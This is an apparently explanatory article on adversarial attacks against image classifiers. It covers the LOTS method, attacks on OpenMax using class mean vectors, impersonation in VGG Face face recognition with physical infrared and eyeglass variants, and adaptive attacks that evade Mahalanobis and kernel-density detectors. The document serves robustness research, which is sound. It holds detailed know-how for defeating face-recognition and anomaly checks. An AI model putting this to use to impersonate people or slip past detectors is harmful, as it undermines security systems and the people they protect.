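The paper also reports failures. For handwritten digits and some low-resolution pictures, the attack often needed a pixel limit so loose that traces of the guide became visible. On a copy of Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the attack on FC7 often stopped far from the guide's embedding. However, matching the raw class scores, which OpenMax uses, was easy on the same network.

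### The LOTS algorithm

L-BFGS-B is slow on large images, so Rozsa, Günther and Boult replaced it with plain gradient steps and named the method LOTS. The name stands for "logits optimized targeting system" in *Adversarial Robustness*. In a companion paper on face recognition from the same year, it stands for "layerwise origin-target synthesis", because the method works on any layer. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) described an earlier attack, hot/cold, which also used a Euclidean loss on the class scores but could target only classes, not an arbitrary vector.

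The gradient that LOTS uses is

$$\eta = \nabla_x\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|t - f(x)\|^2 = -J(x)^{\top}\big(t - f(x)\big).$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each number in the embedding and one column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which its row's number changes with its column's pixel value. The formula multiplies each row by its number's remaining gap and adds the results, so the largest gaps have the most influence on the step.

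As Rozsa and colleagues describe it, the iterative version keeps two copies of the image. One is a working copy $x'$ with fractional pixel values, which starts as the original, and the other is a candidate $x_p$ that a real image file could hold. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the embedding of the working copy and the gradient $\eta$.
2. Divide $\eta$ by its largest absolute entry and subtract the result from the working copy. The pixel value that matters most moves by exactly 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, and every other value moves by 1 or less.
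3. Clip the values to the range from 0 to 255 and round them to whole numbers to get the candidate.
4. Stop if the system gives the candidate the wanted label. Otherwise, go back to the first step with the unrounded working copy.

In the comparison of softmax with OpenMax, an attempt counted as a failure after 500 steps.

Keeping fractional pixel values in the working copy improves the result. If a pixel's gradient is 0.3 times the largest one, the pixel moves by 0.3 in each step. It would never change if the algorithm rounded the working copy after every step. With the fractions kept, it has moved by 0.9 after three steps, which rounds to a change of 1. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient.

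Unlike the attack with a guide image, LOTS sets no fixed limit on how much the image may change. The number of steps limits the change implicitly, because each step changes a pixel value by at most 1. An attack that succeeds within ten steps changes no pixel value by more than 10. An attack that needs all 500 steps could in principle turn a black pixel white, which is why Rozsa and colleagues report a separate measure of visible change.

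The attack stops based on the label, not the distance to the target, so the embedding usually only has to come close enough for the system to change its answer. This keeps the change to the image small, but it leaves many successful images near the edge of the accepted region with modest confidence.

### One step by hand

A network with two inputs and two outputs is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let $f(x) = Wx$ with

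$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad t = (4, 4).$$

The embedding of $x$ is $(2, 2)$. The gaps to the target are $(2, 2)$, and the distance is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83. The Jacobian of a linear function is the matrix itself, so

$$\eta = -W^{\top}(2, 2) = -(2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2,\ 0\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2) = -(6, 2).$$

The first input matters three times as much as the second because it feeds both outputs and has a larger weight. Dividing by 6 gives $-(1, \tfrac13)$, and subtracting this moves $x$ to $(2, \tfrac43)$. The new embedding is $(4, \tfrac{10}{3})$, so the first output has reached its target and the second is $\tfrac23$ below its target. The distance has fallen from 2.83 to 0.67.

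The scaling makes the second step overshoot the target. The gradient is now $-(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, much smaller than before, but LOTS scales it back up to $-(1, 1)$. The input moves to $(3, \tfrac73)$ and its embedding to $(6, \tfrac{16}{3})$, which is 2.40 from the target. On real images overshooting matters less, because a change of 1 on a scale of 255 is small and the attack normally stops once the label changes.

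An attacker could instead treat the two outputs as class scores and try only to raise the softmax probability of the first. That probability depends on the difference between the scores, which equals $x_1 - x_2$, so a scaled step adds 1 to the first input and subtracts 1 from the second. The scores are $(4, 2)$ after one step, $(8, 2)$ after three, and $(22, 2)$ after ten. The probability rises with each step, but after the first step the scores move further from $(4, 4)$.

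### What to aim at

LOTS accepts any target vector, and the choice of target determines whether the result can pass a similarity check. Rozsa and colleagues compared softmax with OpenMax using two kinds of target, both at the level of the class scores.

A **class aiming vector (CAV)** has a score of 100 for the wanted class and −100 for every other class. The attacker needs to know only the wanted class's position in the vector. Softmax would give that class a probability of practically 100%. The CAV sets the direction of the attack, which is not meant to reach these scores, as they are far outside the usual range. Rozsa and colleagues describe this as the traditional way to attack an ordinary classifier, so despite the Euclidean loss, it has much the same effect as an attack on the label.

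The other target is the wanted class's MAV, the average that OpenMax uses. In the three-class example from the account of OpenMax, the MAV of class A is (10, 6, 0), because images of A also look somewhat like B. Suppose the attacker starts from an image of C with scores (0, 2, 9). The gaps to the CAV of A are (100, −102, −109), so an attack aimed at the CAV pushes the score of B down about as hard as it pushes A up. The gaps to the MAV are (10, 4, −9), so an attack aimed at the MAV raises B as well, which gives the image the partial resemblance to B that is typical of class A.

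Aiming at a mean activation vector (MAV) is an adaptive attack, since it makes sense only if the attacker knows or suspects that the system compares embeddings with class averages.

The attacker can also use a single image of the wanted class as the target, as in the experiments with guide images. The attacker runs this image through the network once and records its embedding. The attacked image is more likely to pass OpenMax if the target image is typical of its class. Most images should be typical enough if the attack gets close to them, since only a small share of a class lies in the tail that OpenMax uses to mark the edge of the class.

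Rozsa and colleagues also conjecture that an attacker could average the embeddings of several correctly classified images and get results very similar to those with the MAV. They did not test this, but basic statistics support it. If $\sigma$ is the typical distance of one image's embedding from the class average, the average of $n$ independently chosen images has a typical distance of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

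from it. Four images halve the distance and 25 reduce it to a fifth. The calculation assumes that the attacker's images resemble the training images. Photographs from a different source could have a different average, and collecting more of them would not correct that.

| Target | What the attacker needs besides the network | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | The position of the wanted class in the list of scores | Towards extreme scores, far from real images |
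| MAV | The stored averages, or the training images | To the centre of the class |
| One example | One image that the network assigns to the class | To that image's embedding, typical or not |
| Mean of a few examples | Several correctly classified images | Near the centre, and closer with more images |

If the conjecture is right, hiding the MAVs would protect OpenMax very little, because an attacker targeting the class "goldfish" can find a few dozen pictures of goldfish.

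None of these targets is the one that needs the smallest change to the image. *JMA* (2024), whose attack picks that target, criticises LOTS for aiming at an arbitrary point of the wanted class and for minimising a Euclidean loss, which leaves the distortion of the image uncontrolled. The criticism is fair, although stopping as soon as the label changes reduces unnecessary distortion. The changes LOTS makes are therefore an upper limit on how much an attacker has to alter an image to defeat a defence, and a better-chosen target might need less.

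### Measuring visible change

An attack that turns one picture into another doesn't reveal a weakness in the embedding, so every experiment needs to measure how noticeable the change is to a person. The largest change to any pixel is easy to compute but matches human perception only loosely. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by a lot, but hardly anyone would notice.

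Rozsa, Rudd and Boult introduced the **perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS)** to deal with this. Rozsa and colleagues compute it in two stages. They first align the altered image $x_p$ with the original $x_o$, using a transformation $\Psi$ that can shift, rotate or tilt the picture. They then apply the structural similarity index (SSIM), an established measure that compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in small patches:

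$$\mathrm{PASS}(x_p, x_o) = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\Psi(x_p, x_o),\, x_o\big).$$

A PASS score of 1 means the images are identical after alignment. PASS compares greyscale versions of the images, so it would miss a colour change that left brightness unchanged. The score is also calculated by a formula, without testing human viewers. It is most useful for comparing attacks on the same picture and less useful for deciding whether a change is invisible.

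### Impersonating people in VGG Face

Face recognition is the clearest example of a system that relies on distance between embeddings. A company stores an embedding for each employee, called a gallery template, so it can add new employees without retraining the network. The system accepts a new photograph as a given employee if the distance between its embedding and that employee's template is below a threshold. Similarity-based confidence scores are also based on distance between embeddings.

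In *LOTS about attacking deep features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) compared three ways of using VGG Face, a public network trained to recognise 2,622 people. The first used the end-to-end network, which identifies the most likely person through softmax. The other two compared embeddings from the network with gallery templates, one by Euclidean distance and the other by cosine distance. For both distances, the researchers set the threshold at a false accept rate of 0.001, meaning that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would wrongly produce a match.

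The LOTS attacks started from twelve photographs of actors. Six showed "internal" adversaries, who were in the network's training data, such as Daniel Craig and Kristen Bell. The other six showed "external" adversaries, who were not in the training data, such as Halle Berry and Pierce Brosnan. The attacks aimed to make each photograph pass for every possible target person. On the end-to-end network, some attacks imitated the target's gallery template, and others imitated an ideal softmax output with all the probability on the target.

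| System and target (external adversaries) | People successfully impersonated | Average PASS |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network, ideal softmax output | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| End-to-end network, gallery template | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance, gallery template | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance, gallery template | 100% | 0.992 |

The PASS figures here are simple averages over the six adversaries. On the end-to-end network, the internal adversaries reached almost the same share of targets, between 98.3% and 98.4%. The paper concludes that adversaries could reach all their targets on the distance-based systems, without distinguishing the two groups.

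On the end-to-end network, the attack failed for a little over 40 people per adversary, mostly the same people each time. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising them even in genuine photographs. They borrow the term "goats" for such people from speaker recognition research, in which "wolves" are people who can easily pass for others. Halle Berry and Ewan McGregor fitted the description of wolves, needing smaller changes than the other adversaries. Hugh Laurie, who has a distinctive face, needed some of the most visible changes.

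The recognition system that used cosine distance was more accurate than the one that used Euclidean distance, but it was also easier to attack. Its average PASS was higher for all six external adversaries, though by no more than 0.003. This may be partly because a cosine threshold accepts any embedding in a cone around the template's direction, while a Euclidean threshold accepts only those in a ball around the template. An attack on the cosine system therefore only has to get close to the template's direction, without also matching its length.

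Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using deep features are easier to attack than the end-to-end network. That holds for the systems and settings they tested, but the attacker's task differs between the two kinds of system. On the end-to-end network, the attacker has to make the target score higher than 2,621 other people. On a distance-based system, the attacker only has to get within a threshold distance of the target, and at a false accept rate of 0.001, an average face would match two or three of the 2,622 people without any attack. A stricter threshold would make the attack harder. Rozsa and colleagues expect LOTS would still succeed, but leave open whether people would then notice the changes.

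In statistical tests, the researchers found highly significant differences between all four attacks. The tests got their statistical power from the thousands of targets, but the researchers used only twelve starting photographs, which they picked by hand, so the results are stronger evidence about those photographs than about faces in general. The experiment also left out triplet-loss embedding, an extra step that many face-recognition systems use to bring photographs of the same person closer together and push those of different people apart. The learned transformation for VGG Face was not publicly available, so the researchers could only conjecture that their attack would work on systems that include this step.

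### From image files to cameras

LOTS edits the pixels of a file, but someone standing in front of a camera can change only what the camera sees. Two papers from 2018 attempted attacks under this constraint. *Invisible Mask* used a device that shines infrared light onto the attacker's face, and calculated a pattern of light that would bring the embedding of the attacker's photograph closer to the victim's.

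Besides testing the device on real people, the researchers ran a large simulation using Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of face photographs. They grouped victims by how far their embeddings initially were from the attacker's, and counted how often the calculated pattern brought the distance below the matching threshold. Attackers were very likely to succeed against the victims who started closest. This agrees with the differences between wolves and distinctive faces in the VGG Face experiment, and suggests that an attacker who can choose among many victims has a considerable advantage over one who must target a particular person.

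*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) used printed eyeglasses to fool recognition systems based on VGG and on OpenFace, another public face network. Glasses cover only a small part of the face, but the attacker can make the pattern on them as strong as they like. The researchers designed the glasses to work under different lighting and from different angles, and to look ordinary enough not to attract attention. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes the guide-image attack among other methods. The technical report on CleverHans, a software library for testing models against adversarial examples, documents a version that anyone can run by choosing a layer, a step size and a number of steps.

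## The test of the attack against OpenMax

Rozsa and colleagues tested whether a network that can reject inputs as unknown is harder to fool than one that can't. They used LOTS to attack two versions of the same trained network, one with softmax as its final stage and the other with OpenMax. Both versions had the same weights, so any difference in the results had to come from the final stage.

### Twelve images and about 1,000 targets each

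The network was a public copy of GoogLeNet that recognises the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Rozsa and colleagues computed the mean activation vectors (MAVs) from a single central crop of each correctly classified training image. For the other OpenMax settings, they used the values that Bendale and Boult had chosen for AlexNet in the original paper. They also checked their implementation with Bendale and Boult.

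Eight of the twelve starting images were photographs that both softmax and OpenMax classified correctly. Two were patterned fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, and two were random noise. Softmax classified these four as a coral reef, a coil, velvet and a window screen. OpenMax correctly labelled all four "unknown", so it was right on all twelve images before the attack.

For each image, the attack tried every other known class as a target, which gave 999 or 1,000 target classes per image and about 12,000 attempts per condition. There were four conditions because the researchers attacked both versions of the network with two kinds of target vector, the artificial class aiming vector (CAV) and the MAV of the target class. An attempt succeeded if the attacked version gave the target label within 500 steps.

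LOTS computed its gradient from the network alone and used OpenMax only to check whether the label had changed. This was not the strongest attack available. OpenMax's formula is smooth almost everywhere, so an attacker could write it as one more layer and follow the gradient of its output directly. Rozsa and colleagues argue that ordinary end-to-end attacks can't work on OpenMax because it sits outside the network, but that separation is more a property of their software than of OpenMax.

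### What the attack achieved

The table gives the share of target classes that the attack reached from each image. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published figures and give each image equal weight.

| Starting image | Softmax, CAV | Softmax, MAV | OpenMax, CAV | OpenMax, MAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| Guitar | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 100.0% |
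| Hummingbird | 100.0% | 99.9% | 80.8% | 99.7% |
| Marmot | 100.0% | 99.3% | 64.5% | 99.5% |
| Spider web | 100.0% | 99.9% | 82.0% | 99.9% |
| Stingray | 100.0% | 99.7% | 83.4% | 99.8% |
| Submarine | 99.3% | 96.9% | 76.7% | 97.2% |
| Wine bottle | 100.0% | 99.8% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| Patterned image 1 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 81.8% | 98.2% |
| Patterned image 2 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.9% | 94.7% |
| Noise image 1 | 99.9% | 96.1% | 79.3% | 95.6% |
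| Noise image 2 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 75.3% | 95.1% |
| Average | 99.8% | 98.3% | 79.9% | 98.3% |

LOTS failed against OpenMax in about 2,400 of the 12,000 attempts when it targeted the CAV, but in only about 200 when it targeted the MAV. It failed against softmax in about 200 attempts with the same targets.

Attacking OpenMax didn't require more visible changes than attacking softmax. For the eight photographs, the average perceptual similarity score (PASS) on OpenMax was between 0.988 and 0.997, whichever target LOTS used. With MAV targets, the averages for softmax and OpenMax differed by at most 0.001 on each of the twelve images. The first patterned image needed the largest changes, with averages around 0.95 in every condition.

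Rozsa and colleagues compared the two versions with paired t-tests on PASS, counting every failed attempt as zero. The difference was significant with CAV targets (p < 0.00001) but not with MAV targets (p = 0.741). Because a typical success scores above 0.94 and a failure scores zero, these tests mostly reflect how often the two versions failed rather than how visible their changes were.

### Why two targets were necessary

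OpenMax stopped a fifth of the attempts that used CAV targets, while softmax stopped almost none, so a test with only those targets would have looked like a modest success for OpenMax. It would have appeared to do nothing if the test had used only MAV targets.

Switching the attack's target from the CAV to the MAV raised the success rate against OpenMax from 79.9% to 98.3%, but lowered it against softmax from 99.8% to 98.3%. The MAV is therefore a better target only against OpenMax, which measures distance from it. OpenMax resisted the attack better than softmax only when the target was the CAV.

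Evaluations of newer detectors apply this lesson. *HALO* (2025), which proposes a robust out-of-distribution detector, limits the attacker to a fixed amount of pixel change and chooses which quantity to attack for each detector.

The CAV figures are also worse for OpenMax than they first appear, because Bendale and Boult had expected it to reject most adversarial images made between random pairs of classes. An attack that aims at all 999 other classes covers mostly distant pairs, and it still reached about 80% of them with a target that took no account of the MAVs. However, LOTS kept altering each image until OpenMax gave the wanted label, whereas Bendale and Boult probably had in mind images made without using OpenMax's output. Rozsa and colleagues do not report a direct test of that expectation, which would pass images that already fool softmax to OpenMax unchanged.

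### An input placed exactly on the mean

In the three-class example from the account of OpenMax, the MAV of class A is (10, 6, 0). If an attack moves an input's scores exactly onto this MAV, the distance is zero, so the outlier probability is zero and class A keeps all 10 of its points. Softmax over 0 for "unknown" and 10, 6 and 0 for the three classes then gives A a probability of 98.2% and "unknown" a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

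| Input | Scores for A, B, C | Distance to MAV of A | Score of "unknown" | OpenMax answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine picture of A | (9.5, 5.5, 0.5) | 0.87 | 0.44 | A, with 97.2% |
| Attack on the softmax probability | (16, −8, −8) | 17.2 | 16.00 | unknown, with over 99.99% |
| Attack aimed at the MAV | (10, 6, 0) | 0 | 0 | A, with 98.2% |

OpenMax gives the attacked input a slightly higher confidence score than the genuine picture, because real pictures scatter around the average and the attacked input lies on it.

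Suppose again that the attacker starts from an image of C with scores (0, 2, 9) and, for simplicity, that the scores move in a straight line to the target. On the way to the CAV, the scores never come closer than 11.0 to the MAV of A. At that distance the outlier probability is 99.95%, so OpenMax moves nearly all of A's score to "unknown". On the way to the MAV, OpenMax starts to classify the image as A after about four-fifths of the distance. Its probability for A is 53% at 82% of the distance, 91% at 90% and 98.2% at the end.

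The CAV attack worked better on GoogLeNet than it does in this example. LOTS stops at the first step that produces the target label, when the scores are probably still close to those of ordinary images.

### One target sets all the scores

Bendale and Boult were right that few activation vectors have plausible scores for all 999 other classes, but an attacker who knows the MAV knows where to find them. The distance to the MAV combines the 999 extra requirements into one number, which LOTS reduces step by step.

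Bendale and Boult also hoped that any image meeting all the requirements would look right to a person. The noise images are the clearest evidence against this. OpenMax accepted each of them, after small changes, as a member of about 95% of the 1,000 classes, though the images evidently resembled none of these classes. The average PASS was 0.999, but this may slightly overstate the attack's success, because PASS is lenient with strongly textured images, where the texture hides small changes.

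The argument still holds for attacks that raise one class's score and neglect the rest, which include many of the fooling images that existed in 2015. Checking all the scores catches these attacks, but it is much less effective against an attacker who can compute the class averages.

### How far the result reaches

With MAV targets, any difference in vulnerability between softmax and OpenMax is probably small. The p-value of 0.741 doesn't prove that they are equally vulnerable, since an experiment can miss a real difference, but their success rates never differed by more than half a percentage point on any image. OpenMax was easier to attack than softmax on five images, harder on three and equally hard on four. Treating each image as a single observation gives a 95% confidence interval for the average difference of roughly plus or minus 0.15 percentage points.

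That interval applies to images like these twelve on this network. Rozsa and colleagues chose the photographs from those that both versions classified correctly. The choice of image can matter a lot for the CAV results, which were 64.5% for the marmot and 91.0% for the wine bottle. The MAV results vary much less, so a different twelve images would be unlikely to overturn them. The choice of network is a larger limitation, because GoogLeNet dates from the mid-2010s and OpenMax ran on it with settings borrowed from another network. Better-tuned settings might have stopped more of the CAV attacks, but they would have had less effect on an input near the MAV, where the distance is small under any settings.

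The attack was also white-box and used the exact MAVs. The 98.3% result therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who has to estimate the MAVs from a few images. The attack may work in that case too, but this is still a conjecture.

Boult is an author of both the defence and the attack. He has stood by the result. In the abstract of his 2019 keynote at a machine-learning workshop, *The Deep Unknown*, he describes LOTS as able to attack "the first OpenMax solution" and promises to explain why classic open-set approaches don't really solve the problem of unknown inputs. He had little reason to exaggerate a successful attack on his own method, and his involvement makes it less likely that the test used a faulty copy of OpenMax. However, one laboratory chose the images, settings and attack, and no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison.

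### Low confidence and the missing threshold

The most serious gap in the experiment is that Rozsa and colleagues left out the probability threshold OpenMax uses to reject uncertain answers. They took whichever class had the highest probability as the answer.

LOTS stopped as soon as the label changed. OpenMax classified the original stingray image correctly with a probability of 92.2%. After the attack, it classified the image as a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%. Rozsa and colleagues report both probabilities for all twelve images with goldfish as the target. For the attacked versions, the probabilities range from 6.2% to 36.7%, with an average of 19%.

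A threshold of 38% would have rejected all twelve attacked images. It would also have rejected one of the eight genuine photographs, the bee, which OpenMax had classified correctly with a probability of 15.5%. A threshold low enough to accept the bee would have accepted eight of the attacked images. Bendale and Boult's paper describes OpenMax accepting a crop of a photograph with a probability of 21%, so the threshold there can't have been higher than that. Five of the attacked images would pass at 21%, though the comparison is loose because the crop went through a different network.

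So the experiment does not show that LOTS, run this way, defeats the complete version of OpenMax. However, the low probabilities come from the stopping rule, not from anything specific to OpenMax. When LOTS turned the stingray into a goldfish on the softmax version, the probability was just as low, at 27% to 28%. An attacker who knew about the threshold would change the stopping rule and run the attack for longer.

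Further steps would be enough in the three-class example, where the probability climbs from 53% to 98.2% on the last part of the path. But that example adjusts only the top score. The full algorithm also checks the runners-up. An input at the centre of one class may be far from the centres of these other classes, and then part of their scores moves to "unknown" as well. The probability at the exact MAV therefore varies from class to class, and nobody seems to have published it.

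The attacker can get around this because OpenMax's output depends only on the activation vector. Anyone with the stored averages and Weibull models can calculate the output for any vector before changing the image, then choose a target vector that gets a high probability. The target can come from a genuine image. The original submarine photograph scored 99.9%, so an input with exactly the same activation vector would also score 99.9%.

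It is uncertain how close an attack can get to its target before people notice the changes. The most relevant evidence is the face-recognition experiment, in which Rozsa and colleagues had to pass a distance threshold and still reached every target with small changes. Sabour and colleagues' embeddings, which passed for natural ones by several measures, also suggest that attacks can get close. However, Rozsa and colleagues note that attacks needing more than 500 steps leave highly visible marks. A threshold probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but there seems to be no published measurement of LOTS against OpenMax with the threshold switched on.

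### Later tests of OpenMax

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) closely follows the 2017 results in describing OpenMax as more robust than softmax to adversarial examples in general, but not to those constructed by sophisticated methods. Later experiments have mostly addressed other questions.

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, trained a network on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and treated the other four as unknown. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random unknown image as more unfamiliar than a random known one, so guessing gives 50%. The attack reduced the AUC from 81.2% on clean images to 51.5%, and accuracy on the known classes from 96.0% to 31.8%. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under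 Adversarial Attacks*, cite this work as showing that OpenMax is vulnerable.

It shows a different kind of vulnerability from the one LOTS exploits. Shao and colleagues used attacks that raise the classification loss, with no reference to class averages. If OpenMax responds to an attacked photograph of a known class by answering "unknown", Bendale and Boult would count that as a success, but it lowers the AUC, because the known image now looks unfamiliar. A fall to 51.5% could therefore come partly from OpenMax rejecting attacked images as intended. (The paper also reprints OpenMax's weight formula with the exponential the wrong way round.)

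Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked the highest raw class score instead of OpenMax. Many researchers now prefer this simpler score for open-set recognition. On a small network with 20 known classes, its AUC was 0.83 on clean images. An iterative attack that made unknown images look familiar reduced this to 0.01, which means that in nearly every pair of one known and one unknown image, the detector rated the unknown image as more familiar. The attacker only had to raise one class score and did not have to keep the others plausible. OpenMax was built to catch that kind of change, so replacing it with the simpler score would make an attack easier.

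No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried a feature-matching attack on OpenMax with a modern network. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) came closest in scale, with 16 detectors that work on already trained networks. It did not include OpenMax, and it concentrated on attacks that target the classifier rather than the detector.

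One reason for the lack of interest may be that OpenMax has fallen behind on ordinary images. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which Günther and Boult also co-wrote, cites a large-scale evaluation in which OpenMax did worse than some simple baselines, and notes that a single mislabelled training image can distort its Weibull fit. The paper tests its own method on two large recent networks, with natural images as the unknowns. For each class, the method stores the mean and spread of every number in the embedding, again using only correctly classified training images. It then divides the top class score by the input's total deviation from the mean of the predicted class. If an input's embedding lies exactly on that mean, the deviation is zero and a positive class score becomes infinite, so the stored mean would be the obvious target for LOTS here too.

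## Other feature-distance detectors against an attacker who knows them

OpenMax reduces each class to a single average, which Bendale and Boult themselves considered a crude summary. LOTS might have succeeded because that average was an easy target, rather than because feature distance is a poor basis for confidence. Other detectors describe the training data in more detail, so attacks on them help show which explanation is right.

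### Three other ways to measure distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. They mainly use the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Each class $c$ has its own centre $\mu_c$, and all classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and which numbers tend to rise together. The confidence score of an input with embedding $f(x)$ is

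$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared **Mahalanobis distance**. A deviation adds a lot to this distance only if it is large compared with the usual spread in that direction.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a class has its centre at (5, 5). Each number has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The embeddings (7, 7) and (7, 3) are both at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the centre. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.4 for (7, 7) and 40 for (7, 3), where one number is high and the other low. If the Gaussian model is right, 95% of the class lies within a squared distance of 5.99, so a threshold there accepts (7, 7) and rejects (7, 3). An embedding at the centre has a distance of zero, the best possible score.

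Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by showing that if the embeddings of each class are Gaussian and the classes share a covariance, the class probabilities take the softmax form. They infer that the embeddings of a trained softmax network might be Gaussian, but the proof doesn't establish the converse. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and found that the embeddings of each class were not normally distributed. With thousands of images per class, such a test can detect even small departures from normality, so this result alone doesn't show that the Gaussian model is bad.

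The full Mahalanobis detector combines scores from several layers. Before scoring an image, it shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, because Lee and colleagues found that this separates familiar and unfamiliar images better. To find that direction, the detector computes the same kind of gradient an attacker would use.

**Kernel density** dispenses with the class average. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compare an input with every training image of its predicted class $t$:

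$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_t$ is the set of those training images, $\phi$ is the embedding at the last hidden layer and $\sigma$ sets how close a training image has to be to count. A class can have several separate clumps, and an input near any of them gets a high score. This deals with Bendale and Boult's worry about baseballs in different surroundings. Feinman and colleagues warned that the score might miss an adversarial example very close to the wrong class's data, so they paired it with a second test, which measures how much the network's answers vary when random units are switched off.

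The **k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN)** score of Sun and colleagues doesn't use classes at all. It scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training embedding:

$$r_k(x) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|, \qquad z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. The detector rejects an input if this distance exceeds a threshold, typically set to accept 95% of familiar images. The scaling makes the score depend only on the embedding's direction.

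| Score | Embedding | What it stores | When it trusts an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Class scores | An average and a Weibull curve for each class | The class scores are close to the averages of the top-ranked classes |
| Mahalanobis | Last hidden layer, often with earlier layers | An average for each class and a shared covariance matrix | The embedding is close to the nearest class average, allowing for the usual spread |
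| Kernel density | Last hidden layer | All training embeddings | Many training images of the predicted class are nearby |
| k-NN | Last hidden layer, scaled to length 1 | All training embeddings | At least $k$ training images of any class lie in nearly the same direction |

None of these distances works best on every set of ordinary unfamiliar images. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, k-NN wrongly accepted 29.15% and Mahalanobis 37.94%. Mahalanobis did better on photographs of house numbers, accepting 9.24% to k-NN's 27.97%, but worse on photographs of scenes, accepting 83.50% to k-NN's 47.84%.

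An attacker with access to the network can follow the gradients of all three scores. Sabour and colleagues' experiments gave reason to doubt the scores that rely on individual training images, because the altered pictures often had the same nearest training images as the guide picture.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, who knew its design but not its parameters, and who knew everything. An attacker who knew everything could get past all ten. Three of the detectors used the network's internal embeddings, and of those, only the kernel density detector measured a distance.

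The other two trained a separate classifier to recognise suspicious embeddings. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to the inner layers of an image classifier, and it caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% while wrongly flagging 28% of genuine images. An attack designed to pass the detector defeated it completely. Its changes to the images were 34% larger on average, but the images still looked the same as the originals.

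Xin Li and Fuxin Li compressed the embeddings at each convolutional layer and passed them to a chain of linear classifiers, which accepted an image only if every classifier did. When Carlini and Wagner retrained the chain to catch their attack, it flagged 92% of genuine handwritten digits and 98% of genuine CIFAR-10 images, so it was useless even when no one tried to evade it.

Kernel density also failed on CIFAR-10 without an adaptive attack. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a *higher* density score than the original image. On handwritten digits the score did catch the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for being detected:

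$$\min_{x'}\; \|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log K(x') - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

Here $\ell$ falls until the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and $c$ balances the attack's success against the size of the change. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log K$ over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image's density is at least as high as that of half the training images. The attack first finds an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusts it until its density is high enough.

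The attack worked, but the average change to an image, measured as Euclidean distance, grew from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people could begin to notice it. Describing the training data in more detail thus made evasion harder on digits. Carlini and Wagner suspect this is because kernel density works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and similar classifiers had already resisted attacks on digits fairly well.

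The attacker didn't need the defender's stored data either. When the defender kept 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack succeeded with changes of the same size. Rozsa and colleagues had conjectured that a few images of a class would be enough to approximate OpenMax's averages. This result supports the idea that a small sample can stand in for a detector's stored embeddings, although it doesn't test OpenMax itself.

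### Adaptive attacks on the Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis detector came out a year later and did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On a ResNet (a common image network) trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues report that it caught 95.8% of adversarial examples made with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, while accepting 95% of genuine images. The best earlier detector caught 82.9%.

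Lee and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that used the class centres and covariance to generate images with minimal Mahalanobis distance to a target class, first at the last hidden layer and then across several layers. The images looked like random noise, and the network assigned them to the target class. The detector still separated them from genuine test images better than three competing detectors, and Lee and colleagues concluded that their method "is robust to the attacks".

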